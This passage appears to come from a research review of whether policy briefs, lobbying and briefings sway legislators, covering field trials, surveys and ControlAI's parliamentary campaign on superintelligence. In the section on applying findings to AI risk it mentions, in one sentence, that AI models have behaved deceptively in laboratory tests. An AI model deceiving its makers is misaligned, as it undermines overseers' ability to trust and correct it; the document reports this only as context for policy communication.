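Camp and colleagues also report three trials in a north-eastern state with a well-staffed legislature. The messengers were professionals, first a lobbyist employed by a private college and later the president of a trade association for colleges. Each sent legislators material on state funding for higher education and asked them to support it on Twitter. The table includes the 2016 trial in the southern state for comparison. Its figures are uncorrected.

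| Trial | Messenger | Delivery | Support without the material | Support with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **March 2016** | Caucus staffer | In person | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| **March 2016** | Citizen advocate | In person | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| **May 2016** | College lobbyist | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| **January 2017** | College lobbyist | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| **March 2018** | Trade association president | Email | 0% | 0% |

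None of the lobbyists' efforts had a detectable effect, and repetition didn't help. Legislators who received the college lobbyist's report in both 2016 and 2017 supported the programmes half as often as those who never received it, although the numbers are too small to conclude much from.

In the first two email trials, the lobbyist emailed every legislator to ask for a tweet, but sent only some of them a one-page report on the programme's history, its cost and the jobs it was said to create. Adding this brief to the request had no measurable effect. In the third trial, the comparison group was not contacted, and there was still no measurable effect.

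These three trials do not prove that legislators distrust lobbyists. No staffer emailed the same report for comparison, so the problem may have been email, or the request for a tweet, which hardly any legislator sent under any conditions. Some offices had seen the emails, since they replied, often with a form letter thanking the lobbyist for sharing his views. The requests also came late, when the bills were nearly finished and most members had probably made up their minds. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, during drafting.

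### Dinner, and the office next door

Lobbyists may do better when they meet legislators in a restaurant rather than at the Capitol. For *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose and colleagues worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group for a meeting at the Capitol and another for a meeting in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support the same state policy and post about it on social media.

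The meetings worked in restaurants but not in offices. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize* puts the difference at more than 25 percentage points, while Camp and colleagues report an effect of 12 points for the same study. The larger figure may cover only the people who came to dinner, and the smaller one everyone the firm invited, but neither source explains the gap. Even 12 points would be more than twice the effect of Zelizer's briefings.

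The lobbyist and the request were the same in both settings, so the sender's identity can't explain the result. Grose and colleagues think that people are more relaxed and less distracted over a meal, and that asking someone to give up office time signals that the request is important. Dinner was least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's, much as the opposing think tank failed in Spain. The researchers also note that ordinary citizens rarely dine with their representatives, and that disclosure laws may not capture what happens when lobbyists do. A research institute that wants a reputation for independence might reasonably decide not to lobby over meals.

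The most trusted messenger may be another legislator. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) studied a state where most legislators shared an office suite with one or two colleagues. He compared legislators whose office neighbour had received a briefing on a bill with those whose neighbour had not. He estimated that the effect on neighbours was 80 per cent as large as the effect on the legislators he had briefed.

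The number is less reliable than it sounds. In his later interview Zelizer put it at 60 per cent. His supplementary figures show that when only a member's neighbour had been briefed, the briefing had no effect on the member in the first year and an effect of 6.4 points in the second. Members also chose whom to share office space with, so neighbours tended to be friends from the same party, and the bills were popular ones about veterans. Zelizer expects less of this influence on contested subjects, because members already know more about them.

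He gave the briefings between the fifth and eighth weeks of the session. The legislators he briefed began to cosponsor in about the eighth or ninth week, but their neighbours did so only from about the tenth to the twelfth, which suggests they waited to see what their colleagues did. An author with one good contact in a legislature might therefore get further by helping that member explain a bill to colleagues than by sending the brief to all of them. The member would need the brief early enough in the session for colleagues to notice what the member does.

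### Who pays for advice on AI?

Much of the money behind advice on AI risk comes from people with strong views about it or from companies that sell AI, and both officials and reporters have objected. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes rather than on rules that would constrain technology companies now.

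Fellows are a harder case than briefs because a reader can see who wrote a brief and discount it, while a fellow works inside the office and may decide which briefs the legislator hears about. The fellow has some of the standing of Zelizer's staffer, but someone outside pays the salary. Horizon describes itself as non-partisan. Its defenders can also point out that Congress has long relied on fellows with outside funding, including many scientists, because it employs few technical experts. Without these fellows, an office would be more likely to take its questions about AI to a company. That is a fair argument for having fellows, but the worry remains that one funder pays for so many of them on one subject.

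Research institutes face a related complaint about quality. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that was planning to fund outside work on AI safety. They warned that research in the field was often self-referential and had not faced enough criticism from independent experts. An institute can respond by publishing its methods, naming its funders and inviting reviewers who disagree with it. These steps give sceptical officials more to check than a general assurance of independence would.

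Companies attract the most direct accusations. In October 2025 David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to obtain regulations that would suit it and harm start-ups. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied publicly that start-ups were among its most important customers, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller developers from its main requirements. Readers can check the second claim in the statute. The statute does not show Anthropic's motives, but an official deciding on a bill mainly needs to know what it would do, and the text is better evidence of that than anyone's account of why a company likes it.

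Campaign groups such as ControlAI have a simpler defence because they state openly what they want, so readers know to look for the other side's case. Doberstein's evidence suggests that officials would still trust them less than think tanks, and being open about their aims is unlikely to make up the whole difference.

Legislators sometimes accept arguments from people with an obvious stake in the outcome. Jacobson and colleagues describe a 2019 Idaho law requiring that the public be able to inspect the algorithms courts use to judge whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, was central to drafting the bill. These companies lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had good reason to want the algorithms distrusted. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. Its members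 may not have minded the source because many already cared about open government.

### Does party decide which AI sources legislators believe?

Trust in scientists now differs greatly by party in Washington. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2024) surveyed more than 3,000 American officials and other political insiders. According to Digital Journal, 96 per cent of the Democrats trusted scientists at least partly to provide unbiased knowledge, compared with 63.7 per cent of the Republicans. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that few scientific papers are cited in the policy documents of both parties. Neither study was about AI.

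Between December 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues asked 129 state legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. The parties differed most on companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Republicans also gave more weight to the public, while Democrats gave more to international bodies such as the UN and the European Union, and somewhat more to academics and the federal government.

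The gap between the parties over academics depended on the question. On AI policy in general, Democrats ranked academics second on average and Republicans ranked them third. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social effects and third on security and economic competition. An academic brief on a defined problem might therefore have reached both parties more easily than a general call to regulate AI.

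The survey has several limitations. The few legislators who took part may have been unusually interested in AI. Only about 43 of them were Democrats, so the survey may have missed real differences between the parties. It also put academics and think tanks in a single category, although the civil servants in Doberstein's study trusted one much more than the other. Finally, legislators may rank a group highly without believing what it says. A Republican who wants to hear from companies, for example, may mainly want to know what a bill would cost them.

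Two Colorado bills give some idea of how this worked in practice. The first, in 2021, covered insurers' use of AI. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The second, a year later, restricted facial recognition in schools and policing. Six academics testified for it, more than any other type of witness, and some Republicans voted for it.

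Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped, but the second bill had other advantages. It dealt with the government's own use of AI, which worried some Republicans as well. Its opponents were far less well organised than the insurers had been. Only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little experience of lobbying.

None of this shows whom legislators believe today, because AI has become more partisan since the survey. The researchers expect deference to academics to weaken as the risks feel more concrete. If they are right, conditions for AI briefs are becoming more like those in the Spanish trial than those in Colorado in 2022, and no single author will be credible to everyone. An organisation that wants 72-hour incident reporting in a divided legislature could ask one institute that Republicans trust and another that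 Democrats trust to sign the same two-page brief.

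## Do briefs change what officials think and do?

Officials may like a brief but not intend to use it, or intend to use it but never do so. Most studies measure only whether readers liked the brief, because a short survey is enough for that. A few measured readers' beliefs before and after, or recorded what they did later, and one followed up with local governments up to two years afterwards. These studies cover nutrition, obesity, childcare and tax collection, so applying them to AI risk takes some care.

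### A trial with a placebo brief

Beynon and colleagues ran their trial for the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre, with money from the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie). The brief summarised a scientific review of farming projects meant to improve children's nutrition in developing countries. Projects such as home gardens and biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients) got families to grow and eat more of the promoted foods. But the review found little or no effect on children's nutritional status, though the existing studies might have been too small to detect one.

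The researchers randomly divided the 807 people who had answered their mass email into four groups of about 200. One group received a basic three-page brief. A second received the same brief with an opinion piece by Lawrence Haddad, a nutrition specialist who had helped write the review and whose work about a fifth of participants knew. A third received the same opinion piece, attributed to an unnamed research fellow. The fourth, a placebo group, received a brief on the Millennium Development Goals, the UN's targets for reducing poverty.

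Participants were due to answer four online surveys, before the brief, straight after it, a week later and after three months. To check whether the surveys themselves were changing people's answers, the researchers asked about policies that the brief did not mention, such as treating children for worms. As another check, they asked whether participants knew the work of Antony Sturman, an expert who does not exist, and about 5 per cent said they did.

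The brief mainly led people who had no opinion to form one. At the start, about half of participants had a view on how strong the evidence for biofortification was. Compared with the placebo, the brief raised that share by 27 percentage points. The increase was 17 points for home gardens and 20 for small fisheries. The brief had less effect on whether people had a view about whether the projects worked, with a clear increase only for biofortification, of 22 points. Answers about policies the brief didn't mention, such as worm treatment, did not change in this way, so the effect seems to have come from the brief.

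Most of these new opinions were fairly close to the review's. On a scale from 1 (weak) to 4 (very strong), people who had no view of the evidence on biofortification before reading the brief rated it 1.9 on average. People who already had a view lowered their rating from 2.7 to 2.4, so they still thought the evidence was stronger than the first group did.

The brief may not have caused even this small drop. The tables in the trial report are inconsistent about whether ratings fell by more than they did in the placebo group. The journal version, *What is the impact of a policy brief?* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013), reports no evidence of a change in prior beliefs. The trial could have missed a modest change, since the researchers estimated that a comparison of 200 people would detect only differences of about 0.4 to 0.7 points or more on a scale from 0 to 5.

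People who had called the evidence for home gardens "very strong" found the brief more convincing than other readers did, by about half a point on a five-point scale, although it contradicted them. Interviews suggest this was partly because some readers missed the contradiction. Three people who worked on agriculture or nutrition had kept an overly favourable view, and two of them had not noticed that the brief was more cautious than they were. When the survey asked for the key message, some participants wrote that biofortification was a proven solution, although the brief's first page described it as "not yet a proven solution", according to a World Bank blog post about the trial. When someone who held a different view praises a brief, its author should probably ask what that person thinks it recommends.

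### From intention to action

Right after reading the brief, participants said which of eleven follow-up actions they intended to take. In the next survey, they reported what they had done. The table covers all participants, whichever brief they read.

| Action | Intended it | Had done it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **Tell someone the key message** | 141 | 84 (60%) |
| **Re-read the brief** | 154 | 85 (55%) |
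| **Send the brief to someone** | 138 | 74 (54%) |
| **Read the full study** | 99 | 26 (26%) |
| **Change a policy or practice** | 26 | 9 (35%) |
| **Commission new research** | 20 | 4 (20%) |

Even for the easiest actions, a little over half of those who intended to act said they had done so. Of the few people who planned to change a policy or practice, about a third reported doing so. Beynon and colleagues acknowledge that asking people about their intentions may have inflated these figures by making them more likely to act, or to exaggerate what they had done to seem consistent.

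Readers of the nutrition brief reported no more change than placebo readers when asked about changing a policy or practice, averaging 1.26 and 1.27 respectively on a scale from 1 (no) to 3 (yes). But each person was asked about the topic of the brief they had received, so a placebo reader could report a change inspired by the Millennium Development Goals. Although the placebo was a fair stand-in for no brief when measuring beliefs about nutrition, the questions about actions compared two briefs on different subjects, so the result does not mean that briefs never prompt action.

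The opinion piece had no detectable effect on beliefs, but it seems to have affected sharing. Readers who received it were more likely to say they would tell someone the key message, and Haddad's name made them more likely to say they would send the brief on. His name also made people more likely to report having done so, apparently because they found his version more convincing. Some interviewees who knew his work felt that his name had made them more likely to engage with the brief and remember it.

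The evidence on actions is weaker than the evidence on new opinions. The researchers compared three versions with the placebo on eleven actions at three points in time. With 99 comparisons, about five would look significant by chance. People who thought they had influence over local government reported taking more of the actions, perhaps because they had more chances to act or because they were simply more confident.

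Sharing helps an author only if readers pass the message on accurately. Some readers who shared the nutrition brief's message had presumably misunderstood it, and Beynon and colleagues suggest encouraging readers to forward the whole document instead of their own account of it.

The trial also lost most of its participants. Of the original 807 people, 412 answered the survey straight after the brief, 262 answered a week later and 233 after three months. The groups shrank at similar rates, so comparisons between them are still reasonably fair, but too few people remained to show whether the new opinions lasted. The World Bank post argues that these losses move the results "from the convincing category to the interesting category". That seems right for the findings on action, but less so for the increase in new opinions, which was large and appeared in the first follow-up, before the later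 losses.

Finally, the brief gave readers little to act on because its main conclusion was that the evidence was thin. Beynon and colleagues think a brief with firmer findings and definite recommendations might have done better.

### Approval is easier to win than agreement

Most participants in that trial were not officials. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) tested a brief on elected members of American county, town and city governments. Of the 7,950 invited, 331 (about 4 per cent) finished the survey in early 2022. Nearly half of the 331 were 67 or older. The brief argued that local governments could reduce obesity through zoning (the rules on what people may build where), for instance by allowing homes and shops in the same area.

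The researchers wrote four versions of the brief and assigned them at random. The standard version used plain language and a clean layout. The second presented the risks through simple comparisons and graphics. The third told the stories of people in similar situations, one in an area zoned only for houses and one in a mixed area. The fourth combined the stories with the risk figures. All four had the same section on what local governments could do.

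| Share who agreed | Standard | Risk figures | Story | Story and risk figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy to understand** | 91.5% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 80.7% |
| **Believable** | 80.5% | 76.5% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| **Affected me emotionally** | 25.6% | 28.4% | 38.8% | 36.1% |
| **Gives a strong reason to act** | 58.5% | 51.9% | 31.7% | 42.2% |
| **Likely to use it** | 42.7% | 46.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% |

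Across all versions, 87 per cent found the brief easy to understand and 77 per cent found it believable, but only 46 per cent thought it gave local governments a strong reason to adopt such zoning rules. About 42 per cent said they were likely to use the brief. If Dodson and colleagues had asked only about clarity and credibility, the brief would have looked much more successful.

The versions differed by more than chance would explain on only one of the survey's seven ratings, whether the brief gave a strong reason to act. The standard version scored highest and the story lowest, 27 points apart, a gap that is unlikely to be a fluke even with seven ratings compared. Readers believed the story but saw no strong reason to act on it, perhaps because a story about one person's daily life can make a problem vivid without showing that a new rule would solve it.

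Dodson and colleagues suggest that stories could still help raise awareness early on, because they moved more readers emotionally. The table does show a difference in that direction, but it was small enough to be due to chance.

Officials saying they were likely to use a brief is weak evidence that they did. They answered minutes after reading it in the survey, and nobody checked later whether they had used it. If they kept to their intentions about as well as participants in the nutrition trial, perhaps half would have mentioned the brief to someone and far fewer would have changed anything. The study also had no comparison group that read no brief, so it cannot show that any version changed an official's mind.

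Literature reviews find a similar gap. Diana Arnautu and Christian Dagenais reviewed 22 studies in *Use and effectiveness of policy briefs as a knowledge transfer tool* (2021) and concluded that readers generally consider briefs useful, credible and easy to understand. A 2018 review by Jennifer Petkovic and colleagues found only six studies of evidence summaries for people who make health policy or manage health services. The summaries were slightly easier to understand than full scientific reviews, but where researchers measured use in decisions, the summaries made little or no difference.

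### A story that put legislators off

Advocates often hear that they should tell a story. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested this advice on state legislators in late 2019. The study invited all 7,387 legislators with a working email address, followed up with eight reminders and three rounds of phone calls, and analysed answers from 623.

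One group of legislators read a plain argument for state spending on childcare. A second group read the same case told through the story of Alisha and Jason, a working couple in Denver who could not find affordable care for their two young children. A third group read the argument with a shortened version of the story, and a control group read nothing. All four groups then rated their support for the policies and how likely they were to discuss them with colleagues, introduce them for debate or ask a staffer for a brief on them.

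None of the messages raised support. On a seven-point scale, legislators who read the story were 0.36 points less willing to promote the policies than those who read nothing. They also agreed more with arguments against the policies, such as the claim that parents should plan to stay at home with young children. Favourable beliefs weakened more among Republicans.

"Backfire" is a strong word for this result. The drop in willingness was barely statistically significant, and the story did not significantly change support for the policies. Republicans were 1.7 points less willing than Democrats to promote the policies, a far bigger difference than the story made. The researchers also excluded anyone who spent less than 20 seconds on a message. This rule could not apply to the control group, which had no message to read, so it may have left the groups slightly less comparable. Still, the researchers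 had publicly registered a prediction that the story would help, and nothing in the results supports it.

The same story had increased public support for childcare policies that autumn. Winett and colleagues suggest that legislators read more sceptically because they have to weigh each request against others and a limited budget, and because they themselves use stories to persuade people. Most of the legislatures had debated childcare recently, so many members already had a record to defend. Conservatives may also have disliked the message's emphasis on equity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the plain argument had the same emphasis and did no detectable harm.

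It makes sense for authors to test a brief on the kind of person who will receive it, because friends, donors and members of the public may respond well to a story that makes a legislator more resistant.

### When officials do change their minds

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (2021), Nathan Lee, who also worked on the zoning study, surveyed local and state policymakers across the United States to test how they responded to established expert findings on three policy debates. The findings suited Republicans in some debates and Democrats in others. Lee compared officials who had seen the findings with officials who had not, and also compared officials' answers before and after they saw them. Both comparisons showed policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences moving towards the evidence, whichever party it suited. However, answering a survey doesn't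 carry the serious political risk that voting against the party may.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, also measured what governments did. They worked with Brazil's national association of municipalities, which gave them access to thousands of mayors. Brazilian mayors can decide many local policies themselves, so those who change their minds can often change policy too.

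In a first experiment, 764 officials, most of them mayors, from 579 municipalities estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. They could then trade tickets for a lottery, with a trip to the United States as the prize, for the results of a study done elsewhere. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, and some received the results free.

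Officials who saw a result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, and showed no sign of discounting results that contradicted their beliefs. About a quarter did not change their estimate. The experiment measured beliefs only minutes after officials saw the evidence.

A second experiment lasted much longer. At a 2016 conference for newly elected and re-elected mayors, the team invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on increasing tax revenue, and did not invite another 937. A Brazilian instructor presented several randomised trials that had found that simple reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. Each mayor who came also got a printed policy brief with the same information. About 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended.

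Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities and asked whether they sent reminders. In the control group, 31.7 per cent did. Attending the session raised the share by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, to about 42 per cent. The estimate has a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly range from almost nothing to about 21 points.

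The estimate applies to mayors who attended. Most invited mayors did not attend, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about four percentage points. An organisation planning such an event should use the smaller figure, because it cannot make anyone attend.

The result should not be credited to the brief either. After the conference, the team emailed a link to the brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and few clicked on it. But Hjort and colleagues suggest that having printed copies to share made it easier to pass the information on. When interviewers asked how much reminder letters increase tax payments, answers from towns whose mayor had attended were about a fifth closer to the figure given at the session. This was true of tax officials, who had not been there, as well as of mayors, so somebody must have passed the information on to them.

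The experiment does not show that the research evidence itself persuaded the mayors. Some may only have learned that reminder letters existed, although a third of the control group already used them. Others may have become keener to collect taxes by any method, but the session had no effect on the use of discounts and other financial incentives. Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation from the same people, without the evidence, might have worked just as well.

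The Brazilian result fits the previous section's evidence on the caucus staffer, whose briefings also combined a conversation with a short document. The effect in Brazil was larger than that of any brief sent on its own. In the Spanish trial, for example, a brief from a friendly think tank raised adoption by 1.6 points.

The studies in which officials changed their minds also gave them definite findings about what works. The nutrition brief reported that nobody was sure what works, and the childcare messages mostly made a case legislators had heard before. Perhaps officials respond to clear results that are new to them and resist arguments they have already considered. But the studies also differ in country, subject and type of reader, so this is only a plausible explanation.

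### What should hold for AI risk?

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that briefs give opinions to people who have none. ControlAI's adviser found that most of the British parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many of them have probably never considered whether, for example, a company's safety tests can be trusted. A brief could give them a first opinion on that, and the nutrition trial suggests their opinion would often resemble the author's.

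This is an opportunity for everyone who writes briefs, including companies that want less regulation. If first opinions are as hard to shift as the trial suggests, it matters whose brief an official reads first. The opportunity may be shrinking, because AI is becoming a partisan issue in the United States. An official with no view on safety testing may still have a firm view on regulation in general, and may respond more like the participants who already had opinions.

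Officials are likely to misread briefs on AI risk too. Much of the evidence on AI risk is as unsettled as the evidence on biofortification, and some readers in the nutrition trial turned "not yet a proven solution" into "a proven solution", even though the caution was on the first page. A staffer who reads that models have behaved deceptively in laboratory tests, but usually fail or get caught, could easily tell a minister that "AI systems are deceiving their makers". Before sending a brief, an author could ask a few people outside the field to state its main point from memory, and rewrite the brief if they leave out the doubt.

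The Brazilian result probably applies less well to AI risk. Reminder letters were cheap, several trials supported them and a mayor could introduce them without a vote. Most proposals on AI risk lack all of these advantages. No randomised trials compare countries that license AI developers with countries that don't, and a single legislator cannot pass a law. A 45-minute session on licensing would probably change policy less often than one on reminder letters.

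Smaller requests are more like the Brazilian case. For example, the head of a state emergency agency might be able to set up a voluntary form for reporting AI incidents, modeled on California's, with little money and perhaps no new law. An author who wants a licensing law might start with a request like this, because the official can act on it alone and the author can check whether it happened.

Local data are harder to provide, because few places have figures on harm from AI. In the zoning study, 92 per cent of officials said that data on their own area were important in deciding what to work on. Dodson and colleagues urge authors to include local data wherever possible, noting that officials who valued such data had more than seven times the odds of saying they would use the brief.

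That number compares officials who said they valued local data with the 8 per cent or so who did not, so it does not show that local data make a brief more persuasive. The second group was only about 25 people, and the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 53. The study did not test adding local figures, because officials given the same version read the same text wherever they lived. The child abuse trial did vary local data, and state figures alone did not raise opening rates. An author without local figures on AI harm therefore has less reason to worry than the surveys suggest. It may be enough to describe local exposure, such as which hospitals or water companies in the district would be affected by a serious cyberattack.

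The results about evidence of harm are the hardest to apply, because some of the harms in AI briefs have not happened. The policymakers in Lee's study responded to established findings. A brief on the loss of human control over AI can cite laboratory results, forecasts and arguments, but not a record of past cases. Some officials will reasonably give this kind of evidence less weight. Others may treat it like any other expert judgment, but none of these studies tested that.

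Authors often fill the gap with an imagined scenario. The childcare trial is a reason for caution, since legislators resisted even a story about a familiar problem, and a future catastrophe is much harder to believe. But fewer legislators have a voting record on AI to defend, so they might be more open to a scenario about it. Until someone tests this, a sensible compromise is to put a true story in the email, where stories have raised clicks, and keep the brief for the evidence and the request.

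## What have briefs and briefings on AI risk led to?

Nobody appears to have run a trial that follows a brief on AI risk through to a law. To learn what such briefs have achieved, a researcher has to work backwards from speeches, amendments and bills to the documents and meetings that may have shaped them.

### How to trace influence

The most direct evidence that a brief influenced a bill is matching text. If a campaign group's paper contains an unusual phrase and a bill uses the same phrase a month later, the group probably supplied it, unless both took it from somewhere else. Interviews can help to settle where the phrase came from, but officials forget their sources, and campaigners have an incentive to exaggerate their influence to donors. Timing can rule out influence if legislators drafted the bill before they received the brief, but it is weaker as confirmation, because a brief that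 came first may still have had nothing to do with the bill.

The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the briefings. A researcher can compare legislators who met with a campaign to similar legislators who didn't, but those who accept a meeting are probably more interested to begin with.

In political science, a "policy window" is a short period when events make action possible. John Kingdon, who popularised the idea in the 1980s, argued that a window opens when officials recognise a problem, someone has a workable proposal ready and the politics are favourable. An accident can draw attention to a problem overnight, but a proposal takes months to draft. A brief that officials ignored when it arrived may therefore supply the text of a bill two years later. Researchers who tracked the brief for only six months would count it as a failure.

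### What ControlAI asked for

According to Andrea (2026), who writes for ControlAI, the group briefed over 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026 with a team of fewer than 15 people. By January 2026, more than 110 UK lawmakers had joined its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the number as 125 by May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures.

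The statement they signed is milder than the group's reputation suggests. In it, signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They add that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They do not have to say that they expect extinction, and a Labour member can sign just to hold the government to its word.

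ControlAI also wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and speakers in two parliaments have made this larger request in nearly the same words. Hansard (2026), the official record of the UK Parliament, shows that Lord Fairfax of Cameron made three demands in a House of Lords debate on 8 January. A witness made three very similar demands to a committee of the House of Commons of Canada.

| Lord Fairfax | Canadian witness |
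|---|---|
| Publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat | Publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that poses an extinction risk |
| Prevent its development on British soil | Prevent its development in Canada |
| Champion an international agreement to prohibit it | Begin negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it |

Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him to prepare his speech. He told the House that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, and had done so again two years earlier, before ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians. Because he already held the view, his speech is closer to symbolic use. In the same debate, Baroness Ritchie said that "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers" had led her to understand that no technical solution was in sight, which is a clear example of conceptual use.

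### From the meeting to the debate

García Martínez, the group's policy adviser, says a parliamentarian must be able to explain the issue afterwards in their own words, so she uses lines that are easy to repeat. One is that AI is "grown, not built". Another is a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how AI systems work. In a debate on 8 January, Baroness Foster used the first line and Lord Goldsmith used the second. Lord Clement-Jones used both in a second debate on 29 January. Baroness Cass said she could drop some of her quotations because other speakers had already read them out.

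Both lines were public, so a peer could have found them without ControlAI. Other briefs were circulating too. Baroness Browning quoted one from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and Viscount Camrose praised the House of Lords Library's notes for defining artificial general intelligence.

Observers could easily credit another idea in these debates to the wrong person. On 8 January, Baroness Harding proposed something like the Warnock committee, which in the 1980s worked out ethical rules for embryo research before the science needed them. Three weeks later, according to Hansard, Lord Hunt praised the idea and Lord Tarassenko backed a commission. But Lord Clement-Jones pointed out that a Lords committee had recommended the Warnock approach eight years before.

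Lord Hunt opened the second debate, on an international moratorium on superintelligence, and he too thanked ControlAI for its support. Several peers agreed with him, but Lord Tarassenko called a moratorium unenforceable and Lord Patel said moratoriums would not work. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was desirable but impossible in the short term, and Lord Markham feared that a one-sided ban would leave the development of superintelligence to North Korea.

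The government's position did not change. In both debates the minister replied that existing regulators should handle most AI at the point of use, that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and that £15 million was going into research on keeping AI under control. In the second, Baroness Lloyd said she could not speculate about legislation. Debates of this type end without a vote, so the campaign had put its subject on the record but had not secured any commitments. On 3 February the Lords returned to superintelligence, and Baroness Berger asked when it might arrive. Lord Leong answered that there was "considerable debate", according to Hansard.

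Andrea also credits ControlAI's work with a series of hearings in Canada, at which two people from the group and several allies testified. This claim is harder to confirm. House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025) describes a study of AI, its challenges and how to regulate it, with no particular focus on superintelligence. The ethics committee adopted the motion for the study on 17 September 2025, according to House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). By then, ControlAI's only staff member in Canada had probably been meeting lawmakers for little more than a month. The group may well have influenced whom the committee invited, which is a smaller achievement than getting the study started.

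### What the signatures are worth

About half of the UK politicians whom ControlAI briefed went on to support the campaign. This rate reasonably excludes those who already supported it or who signed without a meeting. But it also excludes everyone who never replied to the group's emails, who were presumably less receptive, so it is weak evidence of how a typical MP would respond.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it among the fastest. The essay discloses that it was written within a community that collaborates with ControlAI. Its figures also allow a less flattering reading. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, while Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign for a climate law gained about 118 MPs a year over three and a half years and ended with the Climate Change Act. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a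 referendum on the EU, won the support of 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had fewer than 50 after 16 months.

ControlAI compares better with the Big Ask when its resources are taken into account. It had about three people working on Parliament, while the Big Ask had ten to twenty. Many of the lawmakers ControlAI met had also never heard of the problem. The Big Ask counted signatures on a parliamentary motion, which commit an MP to less than a public statement does.

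Most signatures come from backbenchers, and the essay suggests one reason policy has not followed: from late 2024 to the end of 2025, UK ministers declared at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and others on the industry's side, and about one with ControlAI. The essay acknowledges that ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. But a campaign that has persuaded a hundred or more backbenchers may have almost no presence in the offices where civil servants draft policy.

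### What its staff say works in a meeting

García Martínez shows parliamentarians the 2023 statement on extinction risk and lets them find the names they recognise among its signatories. She does this rather than open a meeting by claiming that AI could cause extinction, because they have no reason to take her word for it. Her approach fits the evidence that officials judge a message partly by its source. She also brings polls and recent newspaper articles, and says members often ask to keep the articles.

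She tries out new arguments on staff first, because they tell her frankly what they didn't understand. Parliamentarians are usually too polite to say a meeting was a waste of time, so she judges the meeting by what they do next, such as signing the statement or introducing a colleague. She follows up repeatedly when people don't answer, and says nobody has been angry about it.

These are one skilled advocate's impressions, and there is no comparison group. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed, and her group's later rate was nearly one in two. Better technique or a year of alarming news about AI could explain the rise.

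### An amendment with ControlAI's wording

The strongest evidence that ControlAI has influenced a legal text is the House of Commons amendment on emergency powers over AI. According to the essay, Alex Sobel, an MP who supports the campaign, drafted it with the group's input. On 18 March 2026, he and his cosponsors proposed adding it to a government cyber security bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report on possible causes, including superintelligence.

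The wording supports this account. The amendment, as Andrea quotes it, describes superintelligent AI as able to "compromise national security" on its own, evade human control and "upend international stability". Seven weeks earlier, Baroness Foster had thanked ControlAI and then described superintelligence as "compromising our national security and upending international stability". Two politicians in different Houses are unlikely to have chosen such similar words independently, and ControlAI had worked with both.

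This is instrumental use in that a campaign's material went into a proposed law. But any willing MP can propose an amendment, and the House had not considered this one by May. It is also narrower than what ControlAI wants, since a power to switch systems off in an emergency would not stop a company from building superintelligence.

### Written submissions to governments

Governments also invite written comments, which lets authors without contacts in government send them their views. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI from 2023 and 2024. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. The paper concludes that none of the three governments was responsive to the comments it received.

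Colombia is the clearest case. Its science ministry opened a consultation on a national AI plan on 29 January 2024, closed it on 6 February and published the final plan six days later. The ministry said comments had improved the document, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content, and the ministry did not mark any changes. More than half of the respondents were academics.

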